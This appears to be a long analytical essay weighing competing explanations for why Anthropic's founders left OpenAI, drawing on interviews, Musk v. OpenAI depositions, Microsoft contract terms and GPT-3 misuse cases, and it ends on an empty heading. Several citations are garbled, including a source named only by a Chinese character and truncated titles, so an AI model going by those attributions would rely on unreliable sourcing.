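The most revealing account came from a founder who hadn't wanted to leave. He had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety, but over time it "maybe wasn't as good a fit". He doubted that another AI laboratory would be good for the world, and even after the group left, he argued for a long time that they should start a nonprofit and do only safety research. He went along partly because he trusted Dario and Daniela. His account is more believable because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the others. In his case, at least, the safety-priority explanation fits well, and so does loyalty. His account also confirms that the group had not agreed in advance to build a company.

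Tom Brown, recognizable by his background in start-ups, spoke mainly about why he had joined OpenAI. He had wanted to help with AI safety but thought his mathematics was too weak, until people at OpenAI told him he could contribute as an engineer. His account doesn't explain why he left, but it makes it less likely that he cared only about building bigger models.

In the conversation, the founders said they had learned to "make less promises and keep more of them", and they contrasted Anthropic with companies where some departments do damage and others try to repair it. Viewers who knew the founders had worked at OpenAI could take both remarks as criticism of it, though no one accused Altman of anything.

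### The charge of dishonesty

Dario Amodei was less guarded by July 2025, when he told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people". He said anyone who works for a person with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad", however much they advance the technology.

The same profile reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3. He still had no control over when the company released its models, how it deployed them, whom it employed or how it presented itself to the public. Amodei said many of those things "are not things that you control just by training the models". This comes closer than his other explanations to treating the release of GPT-3 as a grievance, but the profile's author wrote the list, and release is one of its four items.

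Jack Clark told Big Technology that the group had spent half its time working and the other half "trying to convince other people of views that we held", but he didn't say which views. His complaint fits a long series of disagreements better than a single quarrel in June 2020.

Ben Mann also discussed his departure on Lenny's Podcast, a show for people who build software products, in the episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars*. The episode description refers to Mann "leaving OpenAI with the entire safety team". That is an exaggeration, since Christiano, for one, went elsewhere. The phrase may not be Mann's own, but it shows how the story has become simpler with retelling.

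Amodei gave his plainest explanation for leaving in a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. In the extended version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was very hard to continue because he felt he couldn't trust someone whose values weren't what they claimed to be, and he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

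That last phrase is missing from the shorter broadcast version, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) reported that concerns about AI safety and governance had led him to leave, which combines two things he had separated. Readers of only that news report would probably take his answer as support for the safety-priority explanation, but in the transcript he says that safety disagreements weren't enough.

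Taken literally, his answer also counts against the deployment explanation, at least for him. A quarrel over when to release GPT-3 would be the kind of safety disagreement he says people can live with. His answer fits better with his demand in 2020 to report directly to the board.

The API may still have contributed to the distrust. 龙 reports that during GPT-3's private trial, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. Companies may have joined the trial between the two lists, or Altman may have sent the wrong file. But if Amodei believed Altman was hiding customers from him, the launch would have alarmed him mainly because of what he inferred about Altman.

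### Replies from OpenAI

In Big Technology's 2025 profile, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to Amodei by saying that the company had always wanted AI to benefit everyone, "not just those who say it’s too risky for anyone but themselves". The remark implied that Amodei and his allies wanted control. The profile reports that some people at OpenAI had thought so at the time and saw his concern for safety as a way to take over the company. Amodei called a similar accusation from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, an outrageous lie. He said he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices and had never wanted it to be the only one building AI.

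The spokesperson also argued that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, funding and model releases had become standard in the industry, "including at Anthropic". This is a good reply to anyone who objects to selling models at all, since by then Anthropic earned most of its revenue through its API and from companies that built its models into their own products.

Other companies' adoption of OpenAI's practices is a weaker reply to someone who thinks OpenAI moved too soon. They may have adopted those practices because they were sensible, or because they couldn't risk waiting once OpenAI had started. The dissenters had reportedly feared such a race, so its arrival doesn't prove them wrong. OpenAI's better argument for early release is still that it could learn from real use, which Altman said in 2020 and the company repeated in 2022.

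OpenAI also disputes the old complaint about selling AGI to governments. According to 龙, Roose's sources described a plan by Brockman and Sutskever to auction the rights, because the two men thought governments would eventually seize such a technology anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Both accounts may refer to the same discussions. If the two executives worked on the idea for a few weeks, the colleague who objected might have taken it for a plan while the company regarded it as a passing thought.

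Altman has been kinder about Anthropic than Amodei has about him. Bloomberg's broadcast quotes him as saying that despite their differences, "I mostly trust them as a company". That fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic's founders mainly wanted power. But he was describing the company as it is now, and being gracious about a competitor carries little risk.

### The accounts compared

| Speaker | Date | Reason given for leaving | Mention of GPT-3 or the API in that account |
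|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | March 2022 | A focused research bet with people who agreed | GPT-3, as the team's past work |
| Dario Amodei | March 2022 | An organization devoted entirely to scaling and safety | GPT-3, as a model they helped build |
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | Shared beliefs about scaling and safety; trust within the group | GPT-3, as past work |
| Dario Amodei | November 2024 | A different vision of how to develop AI honestly and carefully | Says he helped to commercialize GPT-3 |
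| Seven co-founders | Late 2024 | Duty, mutual trust and lack of time | GPT-3, as a sign of what was coming; a suggestion to set up trust and safety work |
| Dario Amodei | July 2025 | Leaders must be honest and sincere | Release decisions, among several he didn't control |
| Jack Clark | July 2025 | Half their time went on persuading colleagues | None in his remark about leaving |
| OpenAI spokesperson | July 2025 | Suggests that critics trust only themselves with AI | Defends OpenAI's model releases as now standard |
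| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | Distrust of the leaders; safety disagreements weren't enough | None |

Amodei's emphasis changed more than his reasons did. In 2023 he could truthfully have said only that he left to work with colleagues he trusted, though he may also have been leaving people he didn't trust. But listeners wouldn't have learned from this that he considered the distrust decisive. His later statements are more informative about why he left if he had been holding back, and less so if he came to see the past differently.

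### Hindsight

The founders now seem to remember 2020 as clearer than it was. Clark told Big Technology that much of Anthropic's story had felt inevitable to the people inside it because they could see how the models would improve. In 2023 Amodei recalled believing that scaling had almost no end, but in his 2020 press statement about GPT-3 he wrote that researchers were probably approaching the limits of scaling. He was writing for OpenAI and may have been playing down the trend to avoid alerting rivals. If he wasn't, he was less certain in 2020 than he later recalled.

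The charge of dishonesty could have grown in the same way. Amodei's harsher statements all came after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. After the dismissal, a former colleague who had once thought Altman evasive might look back and see a pattern.

In this case, though, some of the evidence is older. 龙 quotes a December 2017 email in which Amodei told Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that selling AGI to governments would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. 龙 also reports that in the following years Amodei began to record occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Notes from that time would be much better evidence than anything Amodei has told an interviewer. They wouldn't prove that Altman had misled him, only that Amodei thought so before he had a competing company to promote.

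### What each side gains from its story

Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy. Amodei told Chang that businesses care a great deal about trust, and in the founders' conversation one of them said that customers often choose Claude "because we know it's safer". None of the speakers was under oath, and a story in which careful people left dishonest ones is useful to such a company for both sales and recruiting.

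Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the close the company was worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Each of the seven co-founders held more than $20 billion in stock. Before the sale, Fortune reported that Anthropic had listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

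The founders' wealth doesn't show that they left for money. In early 2021 they had no product and could not have counted on becoming rich, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune also reports that the seven hold almost equal stakes, which fits poorly with the idea that the five other than the Amodeis left over power and credit. The equal split is weaker evidence about Dario, who became chief executive.

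Some critics reject the claim that the founders left over safety because of what they had built. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and Mann had themselves made OpenAI's large models possible. The founders are open about this, and in their joint conversation they described scaling as part of the safety team's work. Critics can fairly call that a bad strategy, but that doesn't mean the founders were insincere. According to The Decoder, Hagey also found plenty of evidence that safety mattered.

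OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer the explanation that Amodei left because he wanted to run things. That explanation avoids awkward questions about how the company treated safety and whether Altman told the truth. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic for customers and staff when its spokesperson made the remark. The spokesperson described the critics' motives but did not answer the accusation of dishonesty.

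Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. The best example is the reluctant founder's doubts about starting another laboratory. Amodei's admission that safety disagreements weren't enough to make him leave is a more mixed example because it weakens the version of the story that Anthropic's admirers like best, but replaces it with an attack on a competitor's character.

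Anthropic's interests also make its founders' silence about the launch of the API harder to interpret. The company depends on revenue from its own API, so it would invite charges of hypocrisy if it complained that OpenAI had sold GPT-3 too soon. The silence since 2023 is therefore weak evidence against the deployment explanation. The 2022 interview is somewhat better evidence, because the Amodeis didn't make that complaint even though Anthropic had nothing to sell yet and they could have expected sympathy from an audience that worried about AI races. However, even that would mean little if they had promised OpenAI not to criticize it.

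## What sworn testimony and court exhibits add

Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, though the court did not decide why Anthropic's founders left. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict.

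The verdict also did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had kept their word. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors took less than two hours and never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Fortune (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jurors' finding, which concerned the filing deadline.

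The emails, messages and depositions are more useful than the verdict for understanding 2020, but they are not a representative sample. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, noted that one large batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. His lawyers wanted proof that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted proof that Musk had tried to control it. Both sides had little use for an argument about when to launch an API, so an exhibit that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that none took place.

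### Sutskever on Dario Amodei's conditions

The most direct testimony about the Amodeis comes from Ilya Sutskever's pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. Many of the questions concerned a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's three independent directors before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

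Sutskever complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked why he blamed Altman for something Amodei had wanted. Sutskever replied that he had blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He said he didn't know the conditions precisely, but he had the overall sense that they were unfair and that Altman should have "rejected them outright".

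This is the strongest sworn evidence for the power-and-credit explanation. A request to run all research and have a rival fired is a request for authority, whatever its purpose. But Sutskever was not a neutral observer. He and Amodei had set the direction of research together, so he would have lost his share of that job if Altman had agreed to the request. He also put his own name in the passage's heading, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya".

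That makes his vagueness puzzling, because the conditions affected him more than almost anyone else. He may have forgotten the details. Or Altman may have negotiated with each man separately and told neither everything, which is roughly the accusation against him in the memo.

The testimony also gives some support to the governance explanation. Sutskever thought Amodei was in the wrong but still blamed Altman for not giving Amodei an answer. In Hagey and Jin's account of 2018, Altman likewise avoided refusing anyone by giving Amodei one assurance and Brockman and Sutskever another. Because people on both sides of the quarrel made this complaint about Altman, it is harder to attribute to rivalry. A kinder reading is that Altman put off answering because he hoped to keep everyone.

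Eddy didn't ask when Amodei had set the conditions. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei set similar conditions in 2018 and again in late 2020, when he said he couldn't work with Brockman. If Sutskever was remembering 2018, the conditions can't have been a reaction to the sale of GPT-3. If he was remembering 2020, "wanted fired" may be a less friendly description of the same demand as "couldn't work with". Hagey and Jin published their article five months after the deposition and may have drawn on it, so the two accounts may not be independent.

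### What Sutskever knew at first hand

The memo's other example from the Amodeis' time at OpenAI was that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Mira Murati. Sutskever testified that he had heard this from Murati, but he didn't say what the two women had disagreed about. Murati led the API launch, so the dispute may have been about that product, but it could as easily have been about staff or budgets.

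Much of the memo rested on Murati's word. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots had come from her.

| What Sutskever wrote or testified | How he knew |
|---|---|
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati told him |
| Altman left Dario Amodei's conditions unanswered | He didn't say, and he lacked precise knowledge of the conditions |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati told him about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive |
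| Altman misreported a company lawyer's view of a safety review | Murati told him |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | He was one of the two |
| Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger with OpenAI in November 2023 | He was on the call |

Sutskever had not checked the Y Combinator story with Lightcap, or the story about the lawyer with the lawyer. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to several people he had named, he said it "didn't occur to me". One of those he had listed as a witness was Peter Welinder, who signed the API announcement with Brockman and Murati. As far as Sutskever knew, no one on the board had spoken to Welinder either. (It is unclear which episode Welinder was supposed to have witnessed.)

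Sutskever's oath does little to make his secondhand claims more reliable. He could truthfully swear that Murati had told him something, but she could still have been mistaken or have told him only her side. He seemed to accept this, saying he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Because his memo also drew on what Murati told him, it doesn't independently corroborate her own complaints about Altman.

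Murati has since confirmed at least one of the stories. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition in which she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. This appears to be the safety review in Sutskever's memo. Her testimony makes her a more credible source for the story about Daniela Amodei, but it isn't evidence for that story, and the model came years after GPT-3.

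Sutskever had conflicting interests. He still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, but he was also running a competing company. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before November 2023, so he may have begun up to two years after Amodei resigned. Sutskever stayed in 2020, and if he already distrusted Altman then, he evidently didn't think it a reason to leave.

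Sutskever had written a second memo for the board, this one critical of Brockman. Lawyers had copies, but Musk's side had not received one at the time of the deposition. If Sutskever's complaints resemble Amodei's, that would suggest Amodei's objection to Brockman was more than personal dislike.

### The merger call

Sutskever knew more about an episode from the weekend after Altman's dismissal. He testified that Anthropic and the OpenAI director Helen Toner had been in contact about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he didn't know who had approached whom. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board. By his account, Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. He had been "very unhappy" about the proposal.

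Eddy brought this up after questions linking Toner to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky to Daniela Amodei. She apparently wanted to suggest that people with ties to Anthropic had been involved in removing Altman. Sutskever had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted directors.

The call fits two explanations for the departures. People who had left to gain power might well want to run OpenAI, and people who had left because they distrusted Altman would have had a reason to reconsider, since the board had just removed him. The deployment explanation fits less well, because by then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and was selling its models far more widely than in 2020. But the Amodeis would have taken charge of future releases, and by 2023 they had a competitor's interests.

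### Distrust in 2017

Older documents are better evidence of whether people distrusted Altman before the departures, because they were written without hindsight. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, while the four were negotiating over control of a planned for-profit company. They told Altman that they hadn't "been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process". They said they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons had changed.

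Two men who later sided with Altman against Amodei had expressed doubts about Altman in writing more than two years before GPT-3 existed. They questioned his motives in one negotiation, not his approach to safety or whether he kept promises to staff. Still, Anthropic's founders can't have invented the complaint about Altman's motives after they left.

In another email that month, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that Altman had in turn "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever. This fits Hagey and Jin's report that Altman agreed with Amodei a few months later about keeping the two from taking charge. Zilis also passed on Altman's remark that the move toward a for-profit had "irked" Karnofsky, who might give more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Karnofsky's view reached Musk through Altman and Zilis, so her account is weak evidence of how strongly he felt. Still, Karnofsky,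 who was close to the Amodeis, probably had misgivings about OpenAI's commercial plans in 2017.

### Altman's messages of October 2020

In September 2020, after Microsoft announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman wrote to him privately in October. According to The Verge, he said OpenAI had no way to "hold a candle to DeepMind" without "many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the way to get the money "with the least compromise". He wrote that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products but would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves".

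These messages date from about two months before Amodei left, and Altman had no reason to expect anyone else to read them. In public he had justified selling products as a way to fund OpenAI's mission, but in the messages he said the reason for taking Microsoft's money was to compete with a particular rival. A colleague who feared a race between laboratories would have found that reason more worrying than the public one.

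But Altman was also choosing his words for Musk. Musk had used the same phrase in January 2018, when he wrote that only Tesla could hope to "hold a candle to Google", which owns DeepMind. Later that year he told Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". By repeating Musk's argument back to him, Altman may have been trying to win over a critic rather than giving his main reason. He also overstated how open the API was, saying it gave access "to everyone" when it still had a waiting list.

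In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had estimated in 2018 that they would need $10 billion to develop AGI. This figure comes from a lawyers' filing rather than testimony, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent it. At $4,800 a year for the API's $400-a-month plan, OpenAI would have needed more than two million customers to raise $10 billion in a year. Early sales of GPT-3 could not have paid for OpenAI's plans, but they could help persuade an investor that its technology was worth paying for, which is close to what Shevlane's interviewee at OpenAI described.

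Microsoft was already considering another investment in OpenAI, and in late October 2020 Altman asked Musk for advice about it. GeekWire found that the companies closed the deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion, and did not disclose it until January 2023. Amodei therefore resigned while OpenAI was preparing to depend on Microsoft for more money, which the public did not know at the time. As vice president of research, he may well have known, but he has denied that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal.

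In February 2021, while negotiating that investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's executives that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". People say such things to investors, and Amodei had already left OpenAI. But if Altman had spoken the same way inside the company a few months earlier, that would help explain why colleagues worried about what he might promise.

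### What Microsoft received in 2019

Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion gave it exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence and an option to invest a second billion. According to GeekWire's description of an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft also gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution.

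Under the approval rights, a major decision needed a majority vote of the limited partners, the outside investors in the capped-profit company. Each partner's vote counted in proportion to the money it had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so OpenAI could not make a major decision without its approval. If Microsoft had contributed its full $1 billion, the other partners had put in about $176 million between them, and outvoting Microsoft would have required more than $800 million from new partners.

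This matches one of Amodei's reported grievances. 龙 recounts that Amodei had tried to prevent such a veto so that OpenAI could keep the Charter's promise to help a safer project. The internal memo confirms that he failed. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent its researchers to the other project, but it would have needed Microsoft's agreement to merge with it.

The memo does not show that anyone deceived Amodei. In 龙's account, Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept his terms, which was apparently true. It is also unclear how many employees saw the memo. Staff who knew only the public announcement would have read that the nonprofit's board controlled the company, with no way of knowing that an investor could block some of its decisions.

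The cap on profits was also weaker than it sounded. In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and therefore not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected most of Microsoft's earnings from the deal to come from OpenAI's use of its cloud service.

### Whether OpenAI could hold a model back

The safety group feared that OpenAI would lose the power to withhold an unsafe model. The approval rights that GeekWire lists cover changes of structure, payments, mergers and dissolution, so none of them would have let Microsoft force the release of a model that OpenAI's researchers wanted to hold back.

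The licence is the more likely source of trouble. GeekWire describes it as a licence to OpenAI's technology in general, whereas Brockman had publicly called licensing an option, not an obligation. Altman's assurance to Musk doesn't resolve the difference, because he wrote only that OpenAI remained free to release its own work, and the safety group was worried about whether OpenAI could withhold it, particularly from Microsoft. He also confirmed that Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI could not have recovered without Microsoft's cooperation or a court order.

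The agreement became public at the trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it runs to 36 pages and quotes its definition of AGI, which is almost identical to the Charter's. The definition matters because OpenAI had said in July 2019 that it would license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-3 fell far short of the definition, so the AGI exception gave OpenAI no grounds for withholding it from Microsoft.

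Published descriptions of the contract don't show whether OpenAI could refuse to hand over a model it considered unsafe. The court exhibits therefore neither confirm nor refute the safety group's fear, as far as OpenAI's legal obligations went.

The testimony and exhibits give more support to the fear that OpenAI would come to depend on Microsoft's goodwill. Murati testified that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her it was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. GeekWire reports that Altman told employees the target came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief. A company under that kind of pressure may find it very hard to withhold a product, even if it is free to do so. However, Murati was describing a period more than a year after the departures, when OpenAI needed far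 more money.

Notes from an October 2020 meeting record Microsoft's executives discussing the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should think about Musk's point of view. So people other than Anthropic's founders shared the worry.

### The board's say over releases

In October 2015, Altman emailed Musk to suggest that OpenAI have a "Safety Board" as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The Verge reports both emails. Musk objected to other parts of the plan, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted the consent rule.

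If such a rule had been in force in June 2020, the dissenters could have asked for a vote on the API. They might have lost the vote or failed to get one, because the dangers OpenAI had documented for GPT-3 were propaganda and bias, which don't obviously threaten humanity. But a vote would have left the decision to people other than Altman, who, according to the complaint Hao reports, had settled the matter before consulting anyone.

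Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about this release.

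Both directors spoke from their own experience, so their accounts are better evidence than most of Sutskever's memo. If OpenAI's board was equally uninformed in 2020, Amodei's demand to report to it directly looks less like an attempt to gain rank, since he could have told the directors about releases himself. But ChatGPT came two years later, and OpenAI launched the API publicly after months of preparation, so the board probably knew about it.

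Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." When the lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that. He acknowledged that the accusation exists, which nobody disputed, but did not say that Amodei had been right to make it in 2020.

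## What happened later to the API and to Anthropic's own models

Later events are better evidence of whether the arguments made in 2020 were right than of why people made them. What customers did with GPT-3, and how rival laboratories responded to it, helps show whether the launch was as risky as its opponents feared. Anthropic's handling of its own models is harder to interpret, because by then its founders were running a company in a market that had hardly existed when they left OpenAI.

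### The misuse OpenAI found

By March 2022, OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had worried most about influence operations (organized campaigns to sway public opinion) and had designed its rules and detection tools partly to catch misleading political content. It then found a lot of abuse that it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

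Spam and racist role-play are harmful, but much less so than the mass propaganda OpenAI had feared since GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper's prediction that propagandists would not adopt the model immediately seems to have been correct. However, OpenAI could count only the people it caught, and government operatives are harder to catch than people advertising fake remedies. OpenAI gave no figure for total abuse and admitted that its internal studies of social impact often raised more questions than they answered.

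One of OpenAI's original safeguards limited the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. OpenAI later tested longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater danger.

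This supports OpenAI's argument that it needed real users to learn. But a pilot with a few customers was enough for it to learn about length limits, and OpenAI could have run one without opening a public waiting list. The medical spam is a better example of something it could learn only from a wider launch, because a small pilot would not have included spammers.

OpenAI eventually adopted learning by release as a general doctrine. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company withheld GPT-2 when it pictured AGI arriving in a single jump. It thought the only way to prepare was to practise for that moment by treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and wants to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Amodei also expected steady improvement, because the scaling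 laws predicted it. His reported case for waiting was mainly about rivals, and OpenAI's doctrine doesn't address that concern.

### AI Dungeon

The best-documented case of abuse involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the start-up Latitude. Players typed what their characters did, and GPT-3 continued the story. The game was about as open-ended as an application can be, and OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to be most wary of open-ended applications. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported that the game had more than a million users and that much of the model's writing was pornographic. In February 2021 Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told the magazine that he hadn't expected this and didn't yet know how to prevent it.

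Some players were also publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the stories and began talks with OpenAI, but Utah Business reported that OpenAI had raised its concerns with Latitude. OpenAI prohibited such content and gave Latitude very little time to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's stricter one. Latitude thought it might have to shut down if it did neither.

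On 26 April Latitude began testing a filter without warning its players. The filter was so crude that a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. Latitude's software banned some players by mistake, and employees read private stories it had flagged. Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* reported the resulting anger over privacy.

This episode largely supports OpenAI's main argument for an API. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 for anyone to download, it could not have made Latitude do anything. But the two companies took about ten months from the API's launch to act, and players then had an alternative. A new company, NovelAI, was building a similar service on GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI did not control, and more than 6,000 people joined its chat server within days. GPT-Neo was much smaller than GPT-3, so they were probably accepting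 lower quality. Still, control through an API protects the public only while people can't get something good enough elsewhere.

Latitude also concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data. It had adapted GPT-3 to the game using a collection of stories, and players found unsafe material in them. Latitude removed that material and trained a new version, but the game kept producing such content. Some players lost their accounts over text that the model had written.

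Latitude had since changed suppliers and had a reason to put some of the blame on OpenAI, but OpenAI's review makes the claim plausible. OpenAI wrote that it had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a product, and had therefore filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. This is the best later evidence for the view that OpenAI should have taken more time before the launch. Retraining the model would have been very expensive, but with another six months OpenAI could have looked harder for the problem before customers found it.

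### How competitors reacted

The record on misuse is of little help in judging the fear that a launch would make OpenAI lose its lead. More relevant is Hao's reporting on how companies reacted to GPT-3 in 2020, and then to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Company | After GPT-3 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model; executives didn't adopt the idea | Executives declared a "code red" |
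| DeepMind | Put more resources into language models | Google merged it with Google Brain to build Gemini |
| Meta (then Facebook) | Researchers asked for resources; leaders weren't interested, so the researchers assembled their own | Mark Zuckerberg committed the company's full resources |
| Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu | Added large models to their other projects | Chinese companies and investors began paying for very large models |

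Researchers at these companies quickly saw the importance of GPT-3, but most of their executives did not. DeepMind was the main exception, and Irving had been arguing for scaling there since 2019.

A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that the delay occurred because no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. The money came once investors believed, because of ChatGPT, that they could earn it back. The dissenters of 2020 had reportedly feared something very similar, that a successful product would convince the people who control budgets. They were right about how it would happen, but the product was ChatGPT rather than the API, and the rush came about two and a half years after the API launch they had opposed.

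Hao credits the API with the new interest in large models, but her account can't separate the API's effect from that of the paper. Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, a design Google had invented, and they could have learned that from the paper alone.

The API may also have hastened the race more gradually, by helping OpenAI find out what people wanted from a language model. In 2022 OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions. It had begun that work to make progress on long-term alignment. ChatGPT relied on the same kind of training, so selling GPT-3 may have brought ChatGPT forward. Amodei's team had helped develop the method of training on human preferences, so on this account the safety group contributed to the product that set off the race.

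### Claude, held back and then sold

Anthropic soon had to decide, as OpenAI had with GPT-3, whether to release its model. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before any public release. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to offer Claude to outsiders, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

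Anthropic held Claude for most of a year before releasing it. Amodei had reportedly wanted OpenAI to do much the same with GPT-3, which OpenAI's staff had for roughly five months before the API launch. The delay with Claude fits the deployment explanation better than anything else Anthropic has done, because a young company gives up revenue and publicity when it holds back a finished model.

But other things could explain the delay. Anthropic was about a year old and had no product business. It could also afford to wait, since its early backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who invested $500 million, according to Big Technology. And the company published its explanation after ChatGPT had appeared, when it had to account for being late to market.

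The delay also exposed a weakness in Amodei's plan for GPT-3, which depended on a long lead over rivals. OpenAI was not far behind Anthropic, and its release of ChatGPT started the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid.

Some observers thought Anthropic had promised more restraint than it showed. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a forum discussion of the 2023 statement, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter added that Anthropic seemed to have released Claude while it was still ahead of the best public models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on an effective altruism forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models. The company later presented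 Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advances on the frontier and, according to the essay, never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

An impression is weaker than a promise, and the commenter was repeating what one unnamed employee said. Still, the two accounts agree with each other and with Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Claude. It seems likely that many people inside and outside the company expected it to stay out of the lead, and that it later stopped trying to do so.

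### From research company to large business

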